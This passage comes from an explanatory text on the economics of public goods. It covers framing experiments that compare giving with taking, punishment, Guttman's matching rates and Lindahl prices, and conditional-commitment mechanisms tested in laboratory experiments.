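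Playing with the same people throughout added 8.7 tokens to the project in the giving game and only 3.6 in the taking game. Gächter and colleagues conclude that strategic incentives to cooperate are weaker when people must refrain from taking. But the difference between the two gains could easily be chance, since their standard errors are 3.0 and 3.8. A real difference would matter a great deal for neighbours like Rome and Greece.

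There is much stronger evidence that people match each other less in the taking game. Before the main game, every student filled in a table of conditional gifts like the one used in Zurich. In the taking game, 42% of students were conditional cooperators and 28% were free riders, compared with 64% and 17% in the giving game. Players also responded less to others' contributions in the repeated rounds of the taking game. In changing groups, when the others had contributed 10 tokens more on average in the previous round, a player contributed 1.7 tokens more in the taking game and 4.3 more in the giving game. In fixed groups, the increases were 4.2 and 6.4 tokens.

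The drop was mainly among people who match only in part. A second classification groups students by how similar their tables are. In it, weak conditional cooperators fell from 20% of students with giving to 7% with taking, while strong ones fell from 39% to 32%. People who match almost fully seem to be less affected by where the tokens start.

Gächter and colleagues used the attitudes and expectations they had measured to simulate 1,000 experiments, with 60 people per version, and see how often other researchers should expect the same result. Contributions were lower with taking in 70% of the simulations. The other 30% showed no difference or the reverse, which helps explain why experimental results have been mixed. The typical simulated gap was about 10%, compared with 27% in the real single-decision game. One possible reason for the difference is that the simulation drew attitudes and expectations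 separately, while people who are willing to cooperate may also expect more from others.

### Do people expect less of each other?

A general preference for taking is unlikely to be the explanation. In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides money with another who has no say. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) pooled 39 experiments and found that dictators left the other person 35.5% of the money when they had to take from that person, but gave 27.5% when they had to hand money over. This is only indirect evidence about public goods, because a dictator has nobody to match and no need to guess what anyone else will do.

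In a public goods game, players' guesses about what others will contribute matter, and they may differ between the giving and taking versions. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, had 255 people in Bonn play once in groups of three, where each token in the project paid every player half a token. They varied whether players gave to the project or took from it, and whether the instructions were neutral or called the game "the community experiment". Players expected the others to contribute about 8 tokens each in the neutral giving game, but only slightly more than 4 in the taking game with the community label. Taking reduced these expectations strongly (p = 0.0001) but actual contributions only marginally (p = 0.085). Earlier researchers had found that people cooperated more when a game was called the "Community Game"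 than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Here the community label reduced contributions, so the effect of a label evidently depends on who reads it.

Lower expectations can reduce contributions in two ways. A reciprocal player gives less because she expects less from the others. A player who dislikes letting people down gives less because she thinks they expect less from her. Suppose she feels γ units of guilt for each token she gives below what she thinks they expect. Giving one more token costs her half a token in the Bonn game and spares her γ units of guilt. She therefore contributes what she thinks they expect if γ is above ½, and nothing if it is below ½. If γ is above ½ and a description leads her to think the others expect 4 tokens rather than 8, she gives 4, even if her view of what they will do hasn't changed.

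The players in Bonn stated their expectations after choosing their contributions, so the expectations may partly be excuses. Someone who had just taken everything may have told herself that everyone else would too. In Nottingham, students in the single-decision game expected an average of 7.8 tokens from the others in the taking version and 9.6 in the giving version. If people add about half a token for each token they expect from others, as students in Prague did, that difference would account for about 0.9 of the 2.2-token gap in contributions.

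But the tables tell each player what the others contribute, so she doesn't have to guess, and even then fewer people match with taking than with giving. Guilt could still play a part, since she might think the others don't expect her to match. However, when Gächter and colleagues asked people in 2022 how guilty they would feel about free riding, they found no more guilt with giving than with taking.

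### Does leaving tokens alone seem less kind?

Most theories of social preferences can't explain the difference in the tables. Inequality aversion depends only on payoffs, which are the same for giving and for refraining from taking. The usual models of reciprocity judge kindness by comparing what a person did with the best and worst she could have done, and those are also the same in both cases.

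The theory of "revealed altruism", which James Cox and colleagues proposed in 2008, does predict a difference. It holds that people reciprocate more strongly when a generous act changes the status quo than when it preserves it. In the giving game, if each of the other three players contributes 10 tokens, the most you can earn rises from 20 to 32. In the taking game, if each of them withdraws 10 tokens instead of none, the most you can earn falls from 44 to 32. You end up in the same position, but only in the giving game have the other players made you better off than you were at the start.

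Gächter and colleagues asked 185 students and 401 American online workers to rate how kind different contributions are, on a scale from −100 to +100. Both groups rated contributions of 10 and 20 tokens as less kind in the taking game than in the giving game, as the theory suggests, although for 20 tokens the difference among the Americans was only marginally significant. But they also rated a contribution of zero as less unkind in the taking game. The theory can't explain this, because contributing zero in that game means emptying the project, which does the most damage to the status quo. People seem to judge others more mildly in both directions when those others refrain or take, which fits with weaker matching.

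It isn't clear that these judgements cause people to match less, because the Prague experiment with computer-imposed gifts suggests that kindness has little influence on matching.

### Do people misread the giving game?

Mistakes may also explain some of the matching in the giving game. In their 2022 study, Gächter and colleagues asked 696 students eight extra questions about the game before they filled in their tables, and paid them a small amount for each correct answer. In the giving game, 13% thought that a person who wants as much money as possible for herself should contribute more when the others do. Only 5% made this mistake in the taking game.

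| Share who are conditional cooperators | Taking | Giving | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 34% | 51% | 17 |
| Without those who miscalculated any payoff | 34% | 49% | 15 |
| Without those who thought matching pays | 34% | 46% | 12 |
| Without those who made any mistake about what serves a person's goal | 35% | 45% | 10 |

Mistakes therefore account for up to 7 of the 17 percentage points. The gap in free riding was 12 points among all students and stayed between 10 and 12 after each exclusion.

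Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments* (2017), reached a different conclusion. In their representative Danish sample of about 2,000 people, the difference between the giving and taking versions was no longer significant once they excluded people who misread the incentives. In that sample, 41% made some mistake with taking and 51% with giving, compared with 29% and 37% of the Nottingham students on similar questions. Fosgaard and colleagues also asked their questions after the game, so people may have given answers that justified what they had done. A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no difference, and even in Nottingham the smallest gap was only just significant (p = 0.042).

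The dispute over confusion in the ordinary giving game takes a new form here. If the parties understand their incentives, giving loses part of its advantage over refraining because people match less in the giving game. The share of conditional cooperators in the taking game stays at about a third regardless of which participants are excluded.

The effect of taking may also depend on a player's politics. *Cooperation, framing, and political attitudes* (Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, 2019) found that left-wing Danes cooperated significantly more in the taking version, while political attitudes made no difference in the giving version.

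### Fines and floors

The gap in Nottingham nearly disappeared when players could punish each other. Gächter and colleagues had another 172 students play 27 rounds in fixed groups with a punishment stage, in which each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit of money and the target 3. The project averaged 43.1 tokens with taking and 44.1 with giving, compared with 10.6 and 16.9 without punishment.

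Students punished more heavily in the taking game. They assigned about 0.12 points for each token by which another player's contribution fell short of their own, compared with 0.07 in the giving game. A player who contributes 10 tokens less than the other three gains 6 before fines. At those rates, the others would fine her a total of roughly 10.5 in the taking game and 6.5 in the giving game, which would leave her clearly worse off with taking but only slightly with giving. Students who were fined for low contributions also responded more strongly in the taking game.

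Ramalingam and colleagues found a similar pattern among 188 people in fixed groups of four, using a return of half a token. Over 20 rounds, punishment raised the amount in the project from 30 to 69 tokens in the taking game and from 42 to 63 in the giving game. After subtracting the cost of the fines, it made groups better off only in the taking game. Each condition had only 11 or 12 groups, but in both experiments punishment helped more when people had to refrain from taking.

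The heavier punishment is puzzling, because people don't seem to think worse of those who take. In a survey by Robin Cubitt and colleagues (2011), people judged failing to give more harshly than taking everything, and the kindness ratings are consistent with this. Cubitt's team also found no significant difference in punishment when people played only once. Gächter and colleagues suggest that players punish more heavily in the taking game because voluntary cooperation is weaker there and needs more support. That would explain why the difference appears in repeated games, where a fine can improve later behaviour.

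A rule against taking can also help. In a fourth version of their game, Khadjavi and Lange again started with 32 tokens in the account and 12 with each player, but only let players add tokens. This is the same as requiring everyone to contribute at least 8. Average contributions rose to 12.8 tokens, from 7.2 when players could also take. Part of that rise is automatic, since nobody could contribute less than 8. But the share of decisions to contribute more than 8 also rose, from 41.5% to 74.8%, which the rule didn't require.

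## How can matching rates produce the efficient amount, and when do they fail?

Somebody has to impose a minimum contribution like the one in Khadjavi and Lange's experiment, and countries have no authority above them. In 1978 the economist Joel Guttman described a method that doesn't need such an authority. Each country first commits to a rate at which it will match the others' contributions. If they all keep their commitments, even selfish countries supply the efficient amount. The mathematics is sound, but a poorer country can end up worse off than it would be without matching, and experiments so far give the idea only modest support.

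### Guttman's two-stage game

In the first stage, the countries announce their matching rates. In the second, each chooses a direct gift and pays whatever it owes in matching. Boadway and colleagues solve this game for Rome and Greece. Call Rome's matching rate m and Greece's μ. From here on, g and h are only the direct gifts, and each country's full contribution also includes what it pays in matching:

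Rome keeps x = 12 − g − mh

Greece keeps y = 12 − h − μg

G = (1 + μ)g + (1 + m)h

In the second stage, the countries already know the matching rates. If Greece matches at a rate of ½ and Rome gives 1 unit, G rises by 1½, so a unit of the public good costs Rome ⅔ of a unit. In general, it costs Rome 1/(1 + μ), where μ is Greece's matching rate, and Rome gives until that price equals its marginal rate of substitution, x/G. Greece does the same at a price of 1/(1 + m), where m is Rome's rate. If both rates are ½, G is 10.3 and each country's payoff, G times its private consumption, is 70.5, compared with 64 when neither matches.

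Neither country would keep its matching rate at ½, though. Rome can buy the public good directly at a price of 1/(1 + μ), or indirectly by getting Greece to give more. When Greece gives a unit, Rome pays m and G rises by 1 + m, so the indirect price is m/(1 + m). With both rates at ½, the direct price is ⅔ and the indirect price is ⅓. Rome therefore raises its matching rate, which leads Greece to give more directly, and cuts its own direct gifts. The indirect route is cheaper whenever mμ is less than 1. Greece makes the same calculation, so the rates rise until mμ = 1.

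At that point the two countries' prices add up to

1/(1 + μ) + 1/(1 + m) = (2 + m + μ)/(1 + m + μ + mμ) = 1.

Each country's marginal rate of substitution equals its price, so the marginal rates of substitution also add up to 1, which is the Samuelson condition. With equal incomes, both matching rates are 1 and each country pays half the cost of every unit. Each country's full contribution rises from 4 to 6, so G is 12 and each scores 72. The game fixes the full contributions but not how they divide into direct gifts and matching, so each country could give 3 directly, or Rome could give 6 directly while Greece only matches.

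None of this requires goodwill. Rome matches because subsidising Greece is the cheapest way for it to get more of the public good.

#### Rates that keep rising

The same incentive could push the matching rates past 1. Suppose both have reached 9. In one equilibrium, each country gives 1 unit directly, pays 9 in matching and keeps 2. G is 20, which is far too much, and each country scores 40. Yet each country would still gain by raising its own rate if both stayed in this kind of equilibrium. As the rates rise, direct gifts shrink towards zero while matching payments use up both incomes. Boadway and colleagues note this possibility in a footnote. In the equilibrium they describe, direct gifts are zero and both countries are worse off than if neither could make binding promises.

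They think we can reasonably rule this outcome out, because it is unstable and each country would have to expect it to persist. At matching rates of 9, if Greece gave 0.1 units less than expected, Rome's best reply would be to give 0.5 more, and Greece's best reply to that would be to stop giving directly. Real governments might not go that far, but they could promise more than is good for them.

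### Lindahl prices

Guttman assumed that a country's demand for the public good doesn't depend on its income. Leif Danziger and Adi Schnytzer (1991) extended the result to more general tastes and any number of countries. They also showed that the outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium, which Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919. In this equilibrium, each party pays its own share of the cost of every unit, and the shares are such that all parties want the same total.

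Suppose Rome has an income of 18 and Greece has 6. Each wants to spend half its income on a public good that costs 1 per unit, whatever its share of the cost. If they split the cost equally, Rome wants 18 units and Greece wants 6. If Rome pays ¾ of the cost and Greece pays ¼, both want 12 units, with Rome spending 9 and Greece 3. These shares are their Lindahl prices. Each country's price equals the most it would pay for one more unit, so a country that values the good more pays more.

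Matching rates produce the same prices without anyone having to calculate both countries' prices. Greece matches Rome at a rate of ⅓, which lowers Rome's price to ¾, and Rome matches Greece at a rate of 3, which lowers Greece's price to ¼. The product of the rates is still 1. Rome contributes 9 in total and Greece contributes 3.

### If only one country can commit

Suppose incomes are equal again, but only Rome can make a binding promise, perhaps because Greek governments often cancel what their predecessors agreed. Greece's matching rate is then 0. Boadway and colleagues show that Rome raises its own rate just enough for matching to replace all its direct gifts, which here is m = ½. Greece gives 6 and Rome adds 3, so G is 9. Rome scores 81 and Greece scores 54.

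Greece does worse than the 64 it would get without matching, even though Rome is now subsidising its gifts. Without matching, Rome gave 4 units unconditionally, but now it gives 3, and only because Greece gives 6. Rome does better than the 72 it would get if both could commit, so it has no selfish reason to help Greece make its promises more credible.

Liu (2014), in *Participation Constraints of Matching Mechanisms*, proved something similar for a wide range of tastes. If two countries both give directly and matching rates are small, each country gains by raising its own rate, even though doing so looks generous, and loses when the other raises its rate. Both gain only if they match each other on fairly equal terms.

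### When the poorer country loses

With incomes of 18 and 6, Greece can lose even if both countries can commit:

| | Rome contributes | Greece contributes | Total G | Rome: G × x | Greece: G × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 9 | 0 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| Both match, at rates of 3 and ⅓ | 9 | 3 | 12 | 108 | 36 |
| Only Rome matches, at a rate of 2½ | 7.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 110 | 31.5 |

Rome contributes 9 with or without mutual matching, so the whole increase in G comes from Greece. Greece gives up half of its private consumption for a third more of the public good. The outcome is efficient, but Greece would rather have no matching.

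Refusing to match Rome's gifts doesn't help Greece if Rome can still promise to match Greece's gifts, because Greece then gets only 31.5. To keep its 54, Greece has to prevent both promises. If neither would be binding without a treaty, it can do this by refusing to sign. So a scheme that needs Greece's consent will fail here unless Rome offers something else in return.

A smaller gap in incomes can also make the poorer country prefer no cooperation. In *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) calculated that, with the same tastes, both countries prefer the Lindahl outcome only if each has between 4/9 and 5/9 of their combined income. When the two incomes add up to 24, each must be between 10⅔ and 13⅓. Voluntary giving favours the poorer country because, as in the neutrality example, two contributors with the same tastes end up with the same private consumption whatever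 their incomes. Lindahl prices remove this advantage, so the poorer country loses unless the increase in the public good makes up for it.

G increases much more when there are more countries, and Buchholz and colleagues found that when there are many, everyone is likely to gain. Suppose nine countries have incomes of 12 and a tenth has 2. Without cooperation, the nine supply 10.8 units in total and the tenth gives nothing, so it scores 21.6. In the Lindahl equilibrium, G is 55 and the tenth country keeps 1, so it scores 55. In both examples, a country that gave nothing before must give up half its income, so it gains only if G more than doubles. When Greece faces Rome alone, G rises only from 9 to 12, so Greece loses.

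#### Matching only what is new

The participation problem also depends on what the countries match. In Guttman's game, matching applies to gifts from the first unit, so it can replace what Rome was already giving without getting anything in return. *Pareto-Efficient Solutions for Shared Public Good Provision* (Dijkstra and Nentjes, 2020) studies a version that starts from what each country gives without cooperation. Each country then faces an exchange rate, which is the amount the whole group will add for each unit that country adds. The rates are set so that all countries want the same increase. The result is equivalent to matching from that starting point, and nobody loses, because each country could have asked for no increase.

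The same idea works when Rome and Greece have incomes of 18 and 6 and start from gifts of 9 and 0. If Rome pays 60% of any increase and Greece pays 40%, both want 3 more units, so Rome adds 1.8 and Greece 1.2. G is still 12, but now Rome's score rises from 81 to 86.4 and Greece's from 54 to 57.6.

Matching only additional gifts seems the most promising answer to the participation problem, but a country that expects it has a reason to give less beforehand, so that more of its later gifts count as new. The countries would need to measure additional gifts from a baseline that none of them could still influence, such as contributions from an earlier year.

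### When the rates don't fit

In Guttman's game, countries choose their own rates and know each other's tastes and incomes. If a treaty fixes the rates, or if the countries misjudge each other, the rates probably won't suit the incomes exactly. Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke (2011), in *Matching as a Cure for Underprovision of Voluntary Public Good Supply*, showed that when this happens, some countries usually stop giving directly. Equilibria in which everyone gives directly become rarer as matching gets stronger. When two incomes add up to 24, both countries give directly only in these cases:

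| Matching rate of both countries | Rome's income | Greece's income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | between 8 and 16 | the rest of the 24 |
| ½ | between 10.3 and 13.7 | the rest |
| 1 | exactly 12 | exactly 12 |

Strong matching leaves so little room for error because a country with a slightly lower income may have to pay more in matching than it would choose to contribute, so it gives nothing directly. Suppose the treaty sets both rates at 1, but Rome's income turns out to be 13 and Greece's 11. Rome gives 6.5 directly, and Greece must match it with another 6.5. G is then 13, more than the efficient 12, and Greece scores 58.5, less than the 64 it would get without matching. With the right rates, about 1.18 for Rome and 0.85 for Greece, it would get 66.

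Buchholz and colleagues proved that if matching rates would be efficient for one distribution of income, any other distribution leads to at least as much of the public good, as long as every country still has some private consumption. They suggest that this may reassure people who worry mainly about too little climate protection. It's less reassuring for the countries that have to pay, since the extra supply comes from matching payments they didn't want to make.

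Matching can even produce too little of the public good if a country runs out of money. In their example, two agents have incomes of 10, and a third has 4 and must add 2 units for every unit the others give. Once the third agent's 4 units run out, the other two give as if nobody were matching them. The total is 8, although the efficient total is 12. The third agent would not agree to such a scheme, because it keeps nothing.

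#### Small rates

Liu recommends promising much lower matching rates. Liu proved that if two countries both give without matching, small matching rates make both better off, whatever their tastes, as long as the rates are similar enough. In an economy like Rome and Greece's, where countries care equally about the public good and private consumption, very small rates help both if neither rate is more than twice the other. If the countries cared three times as much about private consumption as about the public good, neither rate could exceed the other by more than a third.

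These limits apply whichever country is richer. Suppose Rome has 15 and Greece has 9. Without matching, each scores 64. The efficient rates would raise Rome's score to 90 and lower Greece's to 54, so Greece would refuse. Small rates are easier to agree on but leave most of the shortage. If both countries match at a rate of 0.2, each scores 67.5, but G rises only from 8 to 9, a quarter of the way to the efficient amount of 12. If they raised their rates together beyond 0.2, each further increase would lower Greece's score.

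They also require less of governments in other ways. A country can observe what others do now, but can only guess what they would do if contributions were 50% larger. It is also more likely to keep a promise to add a tenth of a unit than one to add three units. Liu points out that countries in Guttman's game pay their direct gifts and their matching contributions at the same time. In practice these payments take time, and a country that has already received the other's gift has a reason not to pay its own share. Liu also finds the structure of the game unrealistic, and quotes the theorists John Moore and Rafael Repullo, who said they presented such mechanisms "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic".

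### Matching inside a small coalition

Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke (2012) found in *Potentially Harmful International Cooperation on Global Public Good Provision* that the total supply can fall when only a few willing countries match each other's contributions. This can happen because the coalition may choose a negative matching rate, so that when one member gives a unit, the others give less. In the case of climate protection, the paper suggests that members could do this by subsidising fossil fuels.

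Suppose five countries like Rome each have an income of 12. Without cooperation, each gives 2, G is 10, and each scores 100. Two of them then form a coalition, while the other three keep acting alone. If the two members match each other fully, each gives 6 and the outsiders give nothing. G rises to 12, but the members score only 72 each. If instead each member withdraws a quarter of a unit for every unit the other gives, neither wants to give anything. The three outsiders then give 3 each, and G falls to 9. The members keep their whole income and score 108 each, while the outsiders' scores fall to 81.

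The coalition commits to giving nothing and leaves the others to fill part of the gap, as a selfish Rome would if it could move first. With these tastes, this danger exists only for coalitions of two or three. If three of the seven countries form a coalition, G falls from 10.5 to 9.6. If a fourth joins, the coalition does best by matching fully, and G rises to 24.

A climate coalition whose members care about the public good for other reasons seems unlikely to choose a negative matching rate, which would amount to subsidising pollution, and its members might not be able to commit to one openly. But Buchholz and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that small groups will match generously. In the example, the two members would each lose 28 points by doing so, because outsiders would stop contributing.

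Other public goods can also undo the effect of matching. Boadway and colleagues considered two countries that pay for one public good first and another later. Only Rome can commit to a matching rate, and only for the first good. If both countries still contribute to the second good, the matching rate changes nothing, because neutrality applies to that good and their contributions to it cancel the effect. Neighbouring states share many public goods, so Rome might win a concession from Greece on clean air and lose it when they divide the cost of flood defences.

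### What happens in the laboratory

Guttman (1986) tested his own approach in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* and found that people gave more when others gave more, whereas the standard theory predicts that they give less. Combined contributions followed a U shape over time. These results count against the standard theory, but conditional cooperators would also give more when others do, so the results aren't strong evidence that people choose matching rates the way Guttman's theory says.

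A later experiment by James Andreoni and Hal Varian (1999) let players offer each other subsidies before a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation rose from one third to two thirds. Players in that game have only two choices, however, while a country has to decide how much to give.

An authority can also set the price of giving. In Josef Falkinger's 1996 mechanism, people who give more than the average of the others receive a subsidy, and people who give less pay a tax. In *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (2000), Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter tested it in many versions of the public goods game and found large, immediate gains in efficiency. The equilibrium for selfish players predicted behaviour rather well.

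*Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* (Bracht, Figuières and Ratto, 2004) compared the two approaches with 84 people playing in fixed pairs. Each player divided 50 points between a private activity, with falling returns, and a public one. Without a mechanism, selfish players would contribute 10 points each to the public activity, while the efficient amount is 20 each. Every pair first played 20 rounds without a mechanism, then 20 rounds with one. In 15 pairs, each player could offer to pay part of the cost of the other's contributions. The remaining pairs played with Falkinger's tax and subsidy, at a low or a high rate.

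| Points given per pair | Predicted | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism (the 15 pairs who later set subsidies) | 20 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| Players set subsidies for each other | 40 | 37.1 | 31.7 |
| Tax and subsidy, low rate | 30 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| Tax and subsidy, high rate | 38 | 52.2 | 39.0 |

In the last five rounds, the subsidies that players set for each other raised contributions by 7.3 points per pair (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.4), about half the gap between what the same pairs had given without subsidies and the efficient 40. In the first 15 rounds, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Contributions under the subsidies also didn't settle near the predicted level, whereas contributions under the tax did.

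The comparison is informative because the high tax rate reduced the cost of giving a point to about 0.53 points, and the players' own subsidies should have reduced it to almost the same level, 0.5, in equilibrium. People evidently responded well to a price the experimenter set but had more trouble setting prices for each other. Bracht and colleagues report that participants found the game with subsidies harder to understand, and suggest that a weak incentive may displace social norms without fully replacing them.

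However, the experiment is a rather weak test of the theory. Moving from the selfish equilibrium to the efficient outcome would have raised each player's earnings from 140 to only 145 points per round, so players had little reason to search for the best subsidy. Every pair also played without a mechanism first, so part of the increase could come from restarting the game or from experience. But either should matter most in the early rounds, and the clearest effect appeared at the end.

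#### Matching gifts to charity

There is much more evidence on a simpler kind of matching, in which a third party adds to people's donations. Epperson and Reif (2018) review it in *Matching Schemes and Public Goods*. Almost all the studies are about charity, and the matching party is a foundation or an experimenter who isn't trying to get others to contribute for its own benefit. Epperson and Reif note that studies in which people match each other focus on pairs.

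Offering a match generally increases what a charity receives, and donors usually don't cut their own gifts in response. In one laboratory study, adding 50 cents to each dollar raised the charity's receipts by 62%. If donors had given the same as before, receipts would have risen by 50%, so donors gave about 8% more themselves. Their response is close to the theory for Rome and Greece, in which a country contributes the same amount at any matching rate if its partner pays only the match.

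It's less clear that people respond to the price. In a mailing to former donors, offering a match raised the average donation by 19%, but matching at 2 or 3 dollars per dollar did no better than matching at 1. An offer to match may also suggest that somebody considers the charity worth supporting. Compared with letters that mentioned a large existing gift, matching had no significant effect on donations in two studies and increased them by 2.4% in a third.

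In Guttman's game, a country raises its matching rate to draw more direct gifts from its partner. If the partner responds mostly to being matched at all and hardly to the rate, a small initial promise to match may help, but neither country has much reason to keep raising its rate to the level that makes the total efficient. Governments that calculate the price of each unit may respond differently from people who get a charity's letter, but none of these experiments tested governments.

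## How do offers of the form "I will if the total reaches this" work?

A matching rate can commit a country to paying for more of the public good than it wants. Rome can avoid that risk by offering to give 6 if the total reaches 12, and otherwise only the 4 it would give anyway. If Greece makes the same offer, both give 6 and each scores 72 instead of 64. Neither gains by withdrawing its offer, because the other would then give only 4.

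An offer of this kind, called a conditional commitment, is a binding promise to contribute a stated amount if others contribute a stated amount. Such offers can suit countries with unequal incomes. If Rome has 18 and Greece has 6, Rome could offer 10.8 and Greece 1.2, each on the condition that the total reaches 12. This is the same split that helped both when they matched only additional gifts. Greece can't be forced into a bad deal, because it chooses both its amount and its condition.

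### Pledges that take effect together

The simplest arrangement of this kind is an assurance contract, in which people pledge money towards a project and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a set total. In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman proved that selfish people will fund such a project whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs, provided that they know how much each of them values it and that one rules out some implausible equilibria.

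Suppose the four players in the token game can each pledge 20 tokens, and the pledges take effect only if all four make them. If the other three pledge, a player earns 32 by pledging and 20 by refusing. If anyone else refuses, she keeps her 20 either way. Pledging never leaves her worse off, but she has no reason to pledge if she expects someone else to refuse, so nobody pledges if they all expect a refusal.

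In 1998 Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract. If the contract fails, the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who pledged. With a bonus of 1 token, a player who expects someone else to refuse earns 21 by pledging and 20 by not pledging, so she pledges whatever she expects the others to do. If all four players reason this way, the contract succeeds and the organiser pays no bonus. But if one player gets no benefit from the project, she will refuse, and the organiser will owe the other three 1 token each.

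Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which delays entry into force until enough states have joined. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty couldn't meet the emissions condition without Russia, which ratified it in 2004. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs 44 named states to ratify it. Several have not, so it has never entered into force.

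A low threshold lets outsiders free ride, as the fourth player could when the other three founded a sanctioning body, while a high threshold lets any holdout block the agreement. Thresholds also protect states only until the treaty enters into force. If withdrawals later leave fewer parties than the threshold required, that alone doesn't end the treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the treaty says otherwise.

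States can also write the condition into their own laws. Some American states have passed laws to award all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have done the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments like these, which each party makes on its own, can together be equivalent to an unconditional commitment by the whole group.

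### Letting players set their own thresholds

An organiser who doesn't know how much people value a public good may set the threshold too high and get nothing. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let the players choose thresholds instead. In their test game, five players each have 10 points and contribute either all or nothing. Each contribution gives every player 6 points.

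| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | – |
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

Each player either states the smallest number of contributors, including herself, at which she will contribute, or refuses to contribute. The computer then finds the largest number of contributors consistent with everyone's statements. If three players say 3, one says 5 and one refuses, three people contribute.

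This alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose three players say they will contribute if the total reaches 3, and the other two refuse. This is an equilibrium. If one of the three refuses instead, the other two don't contribute either, and she earns 10 instead of 18. If one of the two who refused joins on her own, she earns 24 instead of 28. Yet all five would earn more if everyone contributed.

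The solution depends on repeated play. *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann 2015) assumes that players change their statements only when the change wouldn't leave them worse off if nobody else changed theirs, and when the new statement is "unexploitable". A statement is unexploitable if no combination of statements by the others could make the player contribute while earning less than she does now.

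When three of the five players are contributing, an outsider can safely change her refusal to "I will if the total reaches 5." Nothing happens immediately, because the other outsider still refuses. If her offer takes effect, all five will contribute and she will earn 30 instead of 28. Once the other outsider makes the same offer, everyone contributes.

The same caution stops contributions from falling again. Suppose four players contribute, two of whom say 4 and two say 3. If one of those who said 4 lowers her number to 3, nothing changes at first. But the other player who said 4 can now refuse and earn 28 instead of 24, while the three remaining contributors' earnings fall to 18. A careful player therefore keeps her number at 4. Reischmann proved that under these assumptions, the outcomes that last are exactly the efficient ones in which everyone who benefits from the public good does better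 than if nobody contributed. Here that means four or five contributors.

Not every player has to make a conditional offer. If three of the five players offer to contribute only if the total reaches 5, the other two can offer to contribute unconditionally without tempting anyone to free ride, because a single refusal would still cancel at least two other contributions.

#### The experiment in Heidelberg

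*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann 2015), the working paper behind the 2018 article, reports an experiment with 195 people, mostly students. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five, either with conditional offers or in an ordinary game where they could only contribute or refuse. In 15 groups, everyone benefited from the project and knew that the others did too. In the other 24, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from it and knew only whether they themselves would benefit.

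| | Conditional offers | Ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate in the last ten rounds, benefits known | 93% | 60% |
| Contribution rate in the last ten rounds, benefits private | 81% | 53% |
| Groups that settled on one outcome | 14 of 20 | 8 of 19 |
| Settled groups whose outcome was efficient | 14 | 4 |

The rates for private benefits count only players who gained from the project. Both differences in the last ten rounds are statistically significant (p = 0.008), and contributions under conditional offers didn't show the usual decline. When benefits were known, 92% of all outcomes were efficient, including every outcome in the last four rounds, compared with 75% when benefits were private.

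The theory predicted where groups would settle better than how they would get there. Over 90% of statements met its first requirement, but only 41% were also unexploitable when benefits were known, and 53% when benefits were private. These arrangements can also be fragile. In some groups with private benefits, a player tried to free ride in the final rounds, and contributions collapsed completely because the others' offers depended on hers.

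### When players can give any amount

Most countries can contribute some amount between nothing and everything, so an offer has to specify an amount as well as a threshold, as in "I will give x if the total reaches y." If each player can make only one such offer, the group can stay at a low total even when everyone would gain from a higher one. Suppose five players have 20 tokens each, every token in the project pays each player 0.4, and everyone offers 10 if the total reaches 50. Each earns 30, but would earn 40 if they all gave everything. A player who changes her offer to "20 if the total reaches 100" ends the current agreement, because the others can't reach 50 without her. If she offers 20 at a lower threshold, she gives more while the others still give 10.

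The solution is to let each player make two offers. She can keep "10 if the total reaches 50" and add "20 if the total reaches 100". She doesn't have to contribute the extra 10 unless the others make the second offer too.

An early test went badly. *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment in which 110 people played this game for 40 rounds in 22 fixed groups of five. Eight groups could make one offer per player, seven could make two, and seven played the ordinary game. Average contributions didn't differ significantly between the three versions. In about 24% of the rounds with conditional offers, the players' conditions were incompatible and nobody contributed anything. The theory predicted that groups with single offers would get stuck at poor outcomes, but they didn't, and at least one group deliberately broke a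 working agreement to reach a better one.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later, more successful experiment. With complete information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than in the ordinary game. With incomplete information, contributions were still fairly high, but they were equally high in the ordinary game. Allowing only one offer per player reduced contributions in early rounds but not in later ones, so the second offer may matter less than the theory implies.

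Efficiency is a weak standard here too. In the five-player game above, the outcome counts as efficient if three players give 20 tokens each and two give nothing, even though the project gets only 60 of a possible 100 tokens.

Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, tries to make agreements less likely to slip back. After each round, everyone's offers reset to the amounts just agreed, and players see only these reset offers. Players can still change their offers, so the theory depends on each player expecting the others to leave theirs unchanged. Oechssler also cites a 2025 experiment in which conditional offers worked in groups of up to 15, and a fundraiser for Ukraine that collected more than €60,000. Each donor promised X euros if at least X people promised at least as much.

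### Commitment schedules

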